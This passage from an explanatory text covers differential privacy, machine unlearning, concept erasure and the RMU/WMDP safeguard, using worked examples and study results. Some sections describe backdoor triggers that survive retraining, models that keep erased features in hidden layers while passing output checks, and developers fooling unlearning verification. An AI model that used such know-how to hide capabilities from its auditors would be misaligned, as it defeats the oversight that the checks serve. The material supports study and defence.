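The extra person may be in either dataset, so the limit applies in both directions. If ε is 0, every result is equally likely with or without that person, but the results are useless because they cannot depend on anyone's data. A larger ε allows more accurate results but gives less protection.

### One noisy count

Suppose the invented clinic has grown and now treats 40 patients with bipolar disorder, including Anna Berg. Her neighbour already knows who the other 39 are. If the clinic publishes the exact number, the neighbour learns Berg's diagnosis.

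The clinic therefore adds a random whole number to the count. The number is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, with the probability halving at every step.

| Published figure | Probability if Berg is in the data (true count 40) | Probability if she is not (true count 39) |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 39 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
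| 40 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 41 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 42 | 1/12 | 1/24 |

In every row, one probability is exactly twice the other, so *e*^ε is 2 and ε is about 0.69. If the neighbour thought there was a 50% chance that the count included Berg, the published figure can raise that to at most 67%, and it can raise a 10% suspicion to at most 18%. The average error is about 1.3 patients whether the true count is 40 or 40,000, so noise distorts figures for small places proportionally more.

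The neighbour in this example knew everything except Berg's own record. More outside information would not help, because the attacker has the same information in both cases the definition compares. A cleverer analysis would not help either, because it would have to start from a figure that is almost as likely without Berg as with her. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, point out that with this protection, IMDb would have helped an attacker no more against someone in the Netflix data than against someone outside it. Narayanan and Shmatikov had asked for a guarantee of this kind.

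### How losses add up

If the clinic publishes the same count again with fresh noise, the two figures together can be up to 2 × 2 = 4 times as likely with Berg as without her. The factors multiply, so the values of ε add. After ten releases the factor is 1,024 and ε is about 6.9, enough to raise a 50% suspicion to 99.9%. An attacker can get close to this by averaging the figures, because the noise gradually cancels out.

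A data holder can instead set a total ε, often called a *privacy budget*, and divide it among the releases. If the clinic published ten figures with a total ε of 0.69, each would get a tenth of that, and the average error would rise from 1.3 patients to about 14.

The same sum applies when organisations release data without knowing about each other. If the two hospitals that Alice visited had used differential privacy, the sum of their ε values would have limited what anyone could learn about her from both releases. But someone has to track the total, and nobody does this across the many databases in which a person appears over a lifetime. This is partly why Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question.

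Values of ε also add across people, so a guarantee of ε for one person becomes *k*ε for a group of *k*, according to the course slides *Introduction to Differential Privacy (cont.)*. With the clinic's noise, the factor for a family of five would be 2⁵ = 32. The slides recommend an ε between 0.01 and 1 for good protection.

### Smoking and cancer

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the stricter goal that a database should reveal nothing about a person that could not be learned without it. Dwork showed in *Differential Privacy* that this is impossible in general, and that a database can threaten the privacy even of people who are not in it.

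In a later paper, Dwork explains why, using the example of a smoker called Mary. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurer, who knows that she smokes, raises her premiums. The study has harmed her, but it would have done so even if she had refused to take part. Differential privacy is designed to allow this harm, because the purpose of medical research is to produce such findings. It protects Mary only from harm that depends on her own data being in the study.

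Abowd and colleagues made the same distinction when they counted only inferences that relied on a person's own census answers. The distinction is reasonable for deciding whether to join a study, but it leaves out some of the failures in genetics. A correlation found in other people's genomes filled the gap in James Watson's published genome. A differentially private study could have published that correlation, and anyone could then have applied it to the DNA Watson himself had released.

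### Training a model with noise

To train a model with differential privacy, developers calculate at each step how every training example would change the weights, cap the size of each change, and add noise to the total. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used this method throughout the training of a Google language model with a billion weights. They report an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

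δ is a probability added to the right-hand side of the inequality to allow for rare cases in which the limit fails. It has to be tiny, because a clinic that published the full record of one patient in 1,000, chosen at random, would satisfy the relaxed definition with a δ of about 0.001.

The researchers gave VaultGemma the openings of about a million passages from its training data and found none that it continued from memory. Every earlier Gemma model had shown some memorisation. Later attacks aimed at particular passages did extract some text from VaultGemma, though less than from comparable models. The protection also made the model less accurate. It scored 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained without noise.

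VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), not a person or a fact. Some documents appeared in the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. The factor *e*^ε is about 7 for one copy of a sequence, but for seven copies ε is 14 and the factor is about 1.2 million, which is almost no guarantee. These are worst cases, so the actual leak may be much smaller.

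People can easily think a guarantee like this covers more than it does. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database, and has published guidelines to help organisations judge such claims. The mathematics behind the guarantee is right, unlike Netflix's assurance to its users, but it covers one record, not a whole person or everything a model has learned.

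Whether a privately trained model learns a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training data. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) further trained an older language model on Wikipedia articles it had never seen, some of them about recent AI products. When the model wrote about those products, 32.9% of its claims were correct before this training, 37.7% after ordinary training and 31.6% after private training with an ε of 8, so private training had taught it almost nothing about them. The privately trained model also made false statements instead of leaving gaps. In other tests, a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it.

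Differential privacy is useful for hiding a rare fact such as Berg's diagnosis. But a method for making a pathogen more dangerous may appear in dozens of papers, and noise that hides each paper's contribution will not necessarily hide the method they share.

### Matching a retrained model

Differential privacy has to be in place before training. When someone asks for deletion afterwards, the natural standard is a model retrained without that person's data. Training is partly random, so a definition of unlearning has to compare how likely unlearning and retraining are to produce the same weights.

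Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the usual one. Let "retrained" stand for the weights after training from scratch without the forget set, and "unlearned" for the weights after an unlearning method has changed the original model. For every set *R* of possible weights, the method must satisfy both

Pr[retrained ∈ *R*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[unlearned ∈ *R*] + δ

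and

Pr[unlearned ∈ *R*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[retrained ∈ *R*] + δ.

*Certified unlearning* comes with a proof that the method meets this standard. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is *exact*. A model trained with differential privacy meets the standard for a single record even if the developer ignores the deletion request, but the guarantee weakens as requests accumulate.

Exact unlearning is easy for very simple models. The clinic's original five patients spent 20 nights in hospital, an average of 4. If Berg withdraws her data, the clinic subtracts her 5 nights and divides the remaining 15 by the four other patients. The new average, 3.75, is exactly what it would have calculated without her.

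*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of subtraction to image classifiers built from exact formulas. The method took less computation than full retraining and matched its results in all 2,400 deletion requests, up to rounding error. However, when the guarantee covered every weight, the classifier was right only 49% of the time on a standard set of small images. A version built on an existing neural network reached 98%, but could not delete any of the data used to train that network.

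Ordinary neural networks have no such formula. Developers can reduce the work of retraining them by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each, and saving copies along the way. The models vote on each answer. A deletion affects only one model, which the developer can retrain from the last copy saved before the deleted data was used. Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2025), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, note that this takes a lot of storage and computing, especially for language models, and that models trained on less data may be less accurate.

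Approximate methods adjust the existing weights and add enough noise to cover the remaining difference from a retrained model. To choose the amount of noise, the developer needs a proven limit on that difference. This is easiest to prove when the training error is *strongly convex*, or roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so that training always ends in about the same place. A deep network's error has many low points. One newer method does not require convexity. It goes back to an earlier copy of the model, trains it briefly on the remaining data and adds noise. It still assumes that the error changes smoothly with the weights, and its guarantee weakens with each deletion. Bogen and colleagues add that nearly all such methods were developed for models that sort inputs into categories and do not carry over directly to models that generate text.

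Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues propose an unlearning method based on the older privacy rules. The developer first trains a base model on a k-anonymous or differentially private version of the data, then fine-tunes a copy on the original data and deploys that copy. After a deletion request, the developer discards the copy and fine-tunes the base model again without the person's record. In tests on four datasets, this worked about as well as exact methods and took much less computation. But the base model still contains whatever the protected data revealed about the person. With k-anonymity, that could include a diagnosis shared by everyone in the person's group, so what remains after deletion also depends on the choice of privacy rule.

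### One paper among a hundred

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget how to make a virus more transmissible, and uses certified unlearning to remove the paper that first described the method. If a hundred later papers also explain the method, a model retrained without the first paper would still learn it from the others. Certified unlearning has to produce a model that closely matches the retrained one, so it would require the knowledge to stay in place.

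Retraining a model without one web page that gives the WHO's founding date would be perfect unlearning of that page under this standard. But the model would not have lost the date by Deeb and Roger's definition, because its weights would still depend on whether the true answer was 1948 or 1949.

Bogen and colleagues argue that people confuse several different aims when they talk about unlearning.

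| Aim | A success would be | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete data | A model like one trained without the paper | The same method, learned from other papers |
| Remove knowledge | A model that does not contain the method | Background knowledge from which it could work the method out |
| Prevent outputs | A model that never describes the method to users | The method itself, stored in the weights |

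A developer can leave a paper out of a training set, but it is less clear which data to exclude to remove knowledge of a method. Keeping information out of a model's outputs is a separate problem, and filters cannot control what people do with the answers that get through. Removing data and restricting outputs can also be separate aims in law, since a person's deletion request may have nothing to do with the model's outputs.

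Two position papers from 2026 propose opposite definitions of "unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues call the removal of particular examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, judged against a model retrained without any example of it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want "unlearning" to mean only the removal of a precisely listed forget set, and would call the other aims suppression, editing or alignment. The two groups agree on the substance, so a reader of an unlearning claim should ask which retrained model, if any, the developer is using as the standard.

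Triantafillou and colleagues use a dataset of shapes to illustrate the difference between removing the influence of particular examples and removing a concept. The forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still recognises the two circles, because many other circles remain, but gets the star wrong because few other stars do. To remove circles altogether, the developer would have to leave out every circle. If the forget set already contains every example of a concept, removing the examples also removes the concept. Including every example may be realistic for a patient whose diagnosis appears in one document, but much less so for virology, where Triantafillou and colleagues' definition is hard to apply because nobody may be able to list all the relevant texts.

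Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model give a wrong answer. The trigger came from altered training images, and the developer knew of only 10% of them. When the model was retrained without that 10%, the trigger still worked 76 to 100% of the time, because the model learned it from the other 90%.

Conversely, a model can stop answering questions about data that still influences it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who has trained a model on mathematical solutions without permission. If the model later refuses to answer the questions in that dataset, it may seem to have forgotten them, but it may still be better at mathematics in general because it was trained on the solutions. Removing the data's influence would mean removing that improvement, unless a model retrained without the data would have it too.

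### People who did not ask for deletion

Even perfect retraining can expose people whose data was deleted. Anyone who saw the clinic's average fall from 4 nights for five patients to 3.75 for four can work out that Berg stayed for 5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this risk by deleting a tenth of the data from each of 256 small classifiers. An attacker who saw only the new model could do no better than chance at identifying the deleted records. An attacker who saw both the old and new models could tell a deleted record from another record about 95% of the time when shown one of each. The researchers had deliberately made these models memorise their data, so other models may leak less. But anyone who downloads the old and new versions of an open-weight model can make the same comparison.

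Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, are more concerned about the people whose data remains. Suppose the clinic publishes the median stay instead of the average. The five stays are 0, 1, 2, 5 and 12 nights, so the median is 2. After Berg's 5 nights are removed, four stays remain, and the clinic publishes the lower of the middle two, which is 1. That is the stay of Omar Said, who, unlike Berg, did not choose to withdraw.

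An exact median always reveals somebody's value, so the leak could be due to the median rather than the deletion. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for a task that is safe until deletions begin. In a rough version of one of their examples, a support group keeps a list of entries and publishes, with a little noise, how many names have an entry count that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. One entry changes the number of such names by at most 1, so a single release can be differentially private.

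1. An attacker adds three entries for every possible name. A real member now has four entries and everyone else has three, so nobody counts towards the total.
2. The attacker chooses some names and asks the group to delete two of the added entries for each.
3. Each chosen member now has two entries and counts towards the total. Each chosen non-member has one and does not.

Apart from the noise, the new total is therefore a count of the chosen people who are members. The attacker can add more entries and repeat this with other groups of people to collect enough totals for Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attack. Cohen and colleagues prove that for a more elaborate task, an attacker who controls a handful of records can recover almost the entire dataset from any method that imitates perfect retraining.

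These tasks show that matching a retrained model does not guarantee privacy, though they are contrived and don't show that deletions from an ordinary language model expose everyone else. Each new version is another release, and the standard doesn't limit what the versions reveal together. Cohen and colleagues instead propose requiring that deletion requests reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond what the original model and the deleted records already reveal. An exact sum meets this requirement, since a fall from 20 nights to 15 reveals only Berg's 5. Earlier definitions that resist their attacks would forbid even that sum.

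### Why outputs cannot prove forgetting

People who request a deletion can usually see only the model's answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score based on answers alone can show that the data is gone. If a model passes such a test, its developer could still copy the original model's internal features into one of its hidden layers and connect them to the output with weights of zero. The answers and scores would stay the same, but a probe on that layer could recover whatever it could recover from the original.

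The proof concerns what a model could hide, not how often models hide anything. The backdoor experiment gives some evidence that they can do so without anyone intending it. When the researchers edited one late layer instead of retraining, the trigger's success rate fell to between 1.5% and 7.8%. Judged by its outputs, the edited model looked far safer than the retrained one, but its earlier layers still stored the trigger, which returned after one to ten steps of further training.

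Scores based on wrong answers can also reward refusal rather than forgetting. Yoon and colleagues point out that a properly retrained model may still answer some questions about the forget set, because it can work out the answers from other data. A model that refuses every question will seem to have forgotten more than the retrained model. They class WMDP as a test of suppressed abilities because it makes no comparison with a retrained model.

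A dishonest developer could exploit weaknesses in the checks used to verify unlearning. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) changed the responses of image classifiers but not their internal representations. Output checks accepted about 97% of these false claims of unlearning, while a check that compared activations before and after the supposed deletion rejected more than 99%. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that a developer could deceive even checks that replay the retraining step by step.

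Looking inside the model is therefore better, but activations can change without losing the information they carried. Unlearning can also succeed even if a probe still finds something, because a model retrained without the forgotten examples may recognise them from their similarity to others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead retrain several models without the data and check, layer by layer, whether the unlearned model falls within their range. For a large language model, that would mean repeating several times the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

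## Erasing a concept from a model's activations

Concept erasure changes a model's activations so that probes can no longer read a chosen attribute from them. It usually leaves the weights alone, whereas unlearning is meant to change what they contain. Researchers developed concept erasure mainly for fairness. Suppose an employer uses Google's language model BERT to turn each applicant's CV into 768 numbers, and trains a second program to choose candidates using those numbers. The employer does not want gender to affect the choice. Deleting "she" and "Ms" from the CVs is not enough, because a women's college or a netball club can also reveal gender. Concept erasure tries to remove gender from the 768 numbers instead.

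### Two early failures

One early approach, *adversarial training*, uses three networks. An encoder turns text into activations, a classifier uses them for a task, and an adversary tries to predict the unwanted attribute from them. Training rewards the encoder when the classifier succeeds and penalises it when the adversary does.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this on about 166,000 tweets. The model was trained to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, and the unwanted attribute was the author's race, which the dataset's creators had estimated from the tweet's words and the author's location. Half the tweets came from each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe could predict race from the activations with 64.5% accuracy when the model was trained without an adversary. When an adversary was added,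 its accuracy soon fell to around 50% and stayed there, which made it look as though race had been removed.

Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets. When the adversary scored 49.0%, the new probe scored 56.0%. On tweets not used to train the encoder, it scored 59.7%. In three other tests, covering race, gender and age, new probes scored between 57.3% and 63.1%.

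A prediction with 56% accuracy reveals little about the author of one tweet. But if errors on different tweets were independent, a majority vote over 100 tweets by the same person would be right nearly 90% of the time.

The encoder had learned to hide the concept from the adversary it trained against, but a new probe could still detect it. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries and several at once, but neither change stopped the leak completely. Five adversaries brought the new probe's accuracy down to 54.8%, and with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task.

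*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) reports a similar problem in *word vectors*, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a gender direction, and "nurse" lies towards the "she" end of it. One debiasing method set every gender-neutral word's component along this direction to zero. Another trained new vectors that kept most of the gender information in the last number, which users could drop. Both methods worked well by the usual measure, a word's position along the gender direction.

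Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words with the strongest original male bias and the 500 with the strongest original female bias, and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without male or female labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others.

| Test | First method: before | First method: after | Second method: before | Second method: after |
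|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier's accuracy on other words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which had also been closer to "she". The missing information could be inferred from these neighbouring words, much as James Watson's withheld gene could be inferred from the DNA around it. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the methods were "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it". They had picked the most biased words, so the percentages would probably be lower for ordinary vocabulary, but the most biased words are also the most likely to cause discrimination.

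### Removing one direction after another

If one direction is not enough, an obvious remedy is to keep removing directions until nothing is left to find. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, called this *iterative nullspace projection*:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute. Such a probe multiplies each number in the activation **x** by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, which gives the score **w**·**x** + *b*.
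2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along **w**. If **w** has length 1, this replaces **x** with **x** − (**w**·**x**)**w**. The probe now gives every activation the same score. The directions that remain, which the probe ignores, are its *nullspace*.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.

After 35 rounds on a set of word vectors, the accuracy of a linear probe for gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Another kind of nonlinear probe did no better than chance, so a tester who used only that probe would have wrongly concluded the gender information was gone. Ravfogel and colleagues had expected nonlinear probes to succeed and warned users that the method does not protect against them.

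Each round also removes a direction that may contain useful information. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 probes to remove gender from BERT's activations for a set of short biographies, and accuracy at predicting people's professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single projection based on the average activation of each group gave comparable protection and disturbed other information less.

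### LEACE and the equal-means theorem

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) justifies removing averages by proving that no linear probe can get a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean activation. The theorem holds for any loss function that is *convex*, or curves upwards, as the usual ones for training probes do.

With a convex loss, a probe's average loss on a group is at least what it would be if every member received the group's average score, which is **w**·(group mean) + *b*. If all the groups have the same mean, they also have the same average score, so giving every input that score does at least as well as the probe.

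Conversely, if two groups have different means, some linear probe does better than the best constant guess. The constant guess has **w** = 0, and with the standard loss for classifiers, moving **w** slightly in the direction from one mean to the other lowers the average loss.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It replaces each activation **x** with

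*r*(**x**) = **x** − *W*⁺*PW*(**x** − **μ**).

- **μ** is the mean of all the activations, so **x** − **μ** is the distance of one activation from the average.
- *W* is a *whitening* matrix. It rescales and mixes the numbers so that they all vary equally and none correlates with another. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, *W* is Σ^(−1/2).
- *P* keeps only the part of the whitened activation that correlates with the attribute. For an attribute with two values, this part is a single direction.
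- *W*⁺ reverses the whitening. The result is what LEACE subtracts from **x**.

Suppose there are four activations of two numbers each, two from women and two from men.

| Group | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Women | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Women | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Men | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Men | (−3, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The women's mean is (2, 0) and the men's is (−2, 0). The first number is 2 more than the second for women and 2 less for men. The formula subtracts 2 from the first number for women and adds 2 for men, so both means become (0, 0). Setting the first number to zero would also make the means equal, but the average squared change would be 5 instead of 4, and it would remove the link between the two numbers. In this example the two groups end up with identical activations, so no probe of any kind could tell them apart, but the theorem guarantees only equal means.

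LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear probes for gender to chance on BERT's activations for the biographies, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158. This reversed about two-thirds of the improvement, even though the mean activations for men and women were still equal.

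### Four points that a linear probe cannot separate

Suppose a model stores an attribute in two numbers, each 1 or −1, and the attribute is "yes" when their product is positive.

| Activation | Product | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | yes |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | yes |
| (1, −1) | −1 | no |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | no |

The two "yes" points and the two "no" points have the same mean, (0, 0), so by the theorem no linear probe can have a lower average loss than a constant guess. If all four points are equally common, a linear probe trained in the usual way will give each one a 50% chance of "yes". LEACE has nothing to remove, so it leaves the activations unchanged. But multiplying each point's two numbers still recovers the attribute every time.

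Some straight lines can still be more than 50% accurate, because "cannot beat a constant guess" applies to convex losses and accuracy is not one. For example, a rule that answers "yes" only when the two numbers add up to more than 1 is right about three of the four points. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives another set of four points, which a curved boundary can still separate after LEACE.

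The model can do the multiplication itself, without an attacker. A typical layer of a neural network computes weighted sums and replaces negative results with zero. Four such sums are enough to compute |*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|, which equals 2*xy* for these points. The next layer can therefore recover the hidden attribute as a single number that a linear probe, or the rest of the model, can read directly. Later layers can also infer the attribute from its correlates, such as a netball club on a CV, and a check on the erased layer would miss both kinds of recovery.

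Belrose and colleagues therefore also applied LEACE at every layer, which they call *concept scrubbing*. They fitted an eraser to the first layer, passed the erased activations to the second, fitted another there, and so on, because each erasure changes what the following layers compute. When they removed parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model Pythia 12B, its prediction error rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte of text, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting each word by its overall frequency alone. Removing random directions instead raised the error only to 0.63, so most of the damage came from losing the concept. Grammar is unusually important to a language model, and removing a narrower concept might do much less damage. Scrubbing would still remove only what linear probes can detect at each layer. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a model trained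 under such a restriction would learn to store the concept nonlinearly.

### When the attribute correlates with the task

Groups with equal means across a whole dataset can also still differ within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues noted that a probe might be unable to detect gender across a dataset but still detect it among nurses alone. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this is often unavoidable for linear probes.

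The main example is a hospital that shares activations computed from chest X-rays, but not the X-rays themselves. Other researchers may use the activations to detect a collapsed lung, but should not learn from them which patients have a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. Suppose half the patients have a tube, and 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without. Suppose also that the activations contain a score that is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. The score then averages 0.8 for patients with a tube and 0.2 for the others, so it is evidence of whether a patient has a tube.

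One way to make the averages equal is to lower the score by 0.6 for every patient with a tube.

| Average score after erasure | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| No collapsed lung | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| All patients | 0.2 | 0.2 |

After the erasure, a check across all patients finds no trace of the tube, but anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can tell from the score whether that patient has one. Before the erasure, the score added no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis already gave.

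To prevent this, the average score must not depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Let this average be *m*₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and *m*₀ for those without. Patients with a tube then average 0.8*m*₁ + 0.2*m*₀ overall, and the others average 0.2*m*₁ + 0.8*m*₀. These are equal only if *m*₁ = *m*₀, which means the average score doesn't depend on the diagnosis either. The hospital can hide the tube across all patients or within each diagnosis, but if it does both, a linear model can no longer detect a collapsed lung.

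He and colleagues found the predicted leak in practice. They tested LEACE with four image models on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, and information about the erased attribute remained within groups for every model. On real chest X-rays, an attack on all the erased activations did worse than guessing from the diagnosis whether a patient had a tube. Tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, so an auditor could have mistaken the attack's poor result for a sign of safety.

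Their own version of LEACE makes the means equal within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance that LEACE had lost, while the leak within diagnoses stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. By design, it does not remove what the diagnosis itself reveals. With the invented figures above, someone who knows only the diagnosis can guess the tube correctly 80% of the time, and no change to the activations can prevent that.

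### Erasing against every kind of probe

Full erasure means that the activations are statistically independent of the attribute, so no probe of any kind can do better than guessing. This can make diagnoses less accurate. If the X-ray activations contained no information about the tube, any diagnosis computed from them would have to be positive for the same share *s* of patients with and without one. The true shares are 0.8 with a tube and 0.2 without, so at least |0.8 − *s*| of the diagnoses in the first group and |*s* − 0.2| of those in the second must be wrong. These add up to at least 0.6, so the error averaged over the two groups is at least 30%, and accuracy cannot exceed 70%.

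*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives a more general ceiling. Let *X* be the original activation, *X*′ the erased one and *A* the attribute. If *I*(*X*′, *A*) = 0, then

*I*(*X*′, *X*) ≤ *H*(*X* | *A*),

where *H*(*X* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains about the original activation once the attribute is known. Suppose the activations represent four equally common words: "father", "brother", "mother" and "sister". Identifying a word takes two bits of information, one of which is gender, so perfect erasure can keep at most one bit. Moving "father" and "mother" to one point and "brother" and "sister" to another reaches this ceiling.

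But pairing "father" with "sister" and "brother" with "mother" also keeps one bit, even though nobody could then tell who is a parent. When all activations are equally likely, the method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* accepts any such pairing, even a random one. Its ceiling measures only how much information survives, so a pairing can reach the ceiling and still lose the information a user needs.

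The proof also assumes that there is a finite list of possible activations with known probabilities, and that no activation occurs in more than one group. The ceiling can be reached only if the groups have the same set of probabilities, in any order. For real activations, the researchers had to estimate the probabilities from samples. Their method leaked less than other methods when they erased religion from the representations of online comments, but the guarantee of zero leakage no longer strictly applied.

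Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, took a more practical approach with Obliviator, a method that gradually reshapes the activations to reduce a measure of how well smooth functions of the activations can track the attribute. With suitable settings, the measure's true value is zero only if the activations and the attribute are independent, but Obliviator has to estimate it from a limited sample. Nonlinear probes still scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after earlier methods, even in the best case on each dataset, but scored close to chance after Obliviator.

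How much useful information was lost depended on the model and the data. Obliviator preserved more of it in newer language models than in BERT, and less when the training sample was skewed, for example when one group had written 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. In DeepSeek, one of the newer models, removing gender reduced profession accuracy only mildly when profession labels guided the erasure. Akbari and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and is not necessarily inherent in the world. That may explain the differences between models, but part of the loss is inherent, since the 70% limit in the X-ray example follows from the patients alone.

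In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reduced the loss of other information further. They trained one network to produce the erased activations and another to rebuild the originals from the erased activations and the attribute. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased activations are independent of the attribute in the whole population, no probe can recover the attribute and no other information is lost. On BERT's activations for the biographies, with gender probes at about 56% accuracy, close to chance, profession accuracy was about 74% with their method and about 56% with Obliviator, or 61% when Obliviator was given profession labels.

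Simai and colleagues' result is a large practical improvement, but their proof does not cover the network they trained. They state that training on a finite sample may not reach the ideal conditions the proof requires. The proof also assumes that everything else in the activations is independent of the attribute, but the men and women in the biographies have different professions. In their simulations, small departures from this assumption did little harm.

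Belrose and colleagues conjectured that protecting against every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations is intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the attribute could be present in encrypted form, which no tester could detect. Saillenfest and Lemberger try to make the groups' distributions match in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), and they also call the problem largely open. The newer methods have made nonlinear erasure much more useful, but none has a proof that covers real activations and every possible probe.

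### What an erasure claim may assert

A sound claim about LEACE could read: "On the activations at this layer that were used to fit the eraser, no linear probe predicts gender with a lower average convex loss than a constant guess." This is a theorem, so it needs no experiment. Reporting the score of a linear probe trained on the same data adds no evidence because, as He and colleagues point out, the probe will score exactly at chance by construction. On new data the group means will differ at least slightly, and only a test on that data can show how much information about gender a probe can recover.

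Claims about nonlinear probes have to be empirical. A developer can report which probes testers trained from scratch on the erased activations, how those probes scored on new data compared with chance, and how they scored within each group that matters for the task. A score near chance shows only that those probes failed with that much training data. The claim therefore holds only for the kinds of attackers specified in it, just as k-anonymity's protection depended on the assumption that an attacker knew only certain attributes.

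It also matters whether the attacker has only the activations. A hospital that shares erased activations but keeps the X-rays can reasonably rely on erasure, within the limits of its tests. But someone who has the original input and the model can recompute the activations without the eraser. An eraser also gives little protection in an open-weight model, because users can remove it. Developers who want such a model to lose hazardous knowledge have to change its weights, as the unlearning method RMU does.

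## Unlearning hazardous knowledge by disrupting activations

LEACE removes from a model's activations any information a linear probe could use to read one attribute. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) is a cruder method that changes some of the model's weights so that any text on a hazardous subject disrupts the activations, leaving little usable information for the later layers.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They wanted a safeguard that would still work after a jailbreak.

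### Questions close to the dangerous ones

WMDP has 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four possible answers. Academics and consultants worked out how an attacker might use a language model, then wrote questions such an attacker might ask. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The work cost more than $200,000.

A public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so the questions instead cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. For example, research on making known pathogens more dangerous is a step towards developing new ones, so Li and colleagues expected a model that unlearned this research to also lose much of its knowledge of how to develop new pathogens.

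That reasoning relies on correlation, as the recovery of James Watson's withheld gene did. In ordinary models, knowledge of the neighbouring facts is probably correlated with knowledge of the dangerous ones. But once a developer changes a model to lower its score, the score may fall without a matching loss of dangerous knowledge.

Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. They were more cautious about high scores, because a model might know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into the steps of an attack. Later evidence has supported this caution much better than their claim about low scores.

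### Pushing activations towards a random vector

RMU trains a model on two collections of text, one hazardous and one harmless. At a chosen layer, training tries to minimise

‖**a**′ − *c***u**‖² on hazardous text + α‖**a**′ − **a**‖² on harmless text.

- **a**′ is the activation in the model under training, and **a** is the original model's activation for the same text.
- **u** is a vector of length 1 that points in a random direction. RMU picks it once, before training, and then keeps it fixed.
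- *c* sets how far along that direction the hazardous activations should go.
- α sets how much the harmless text counts.

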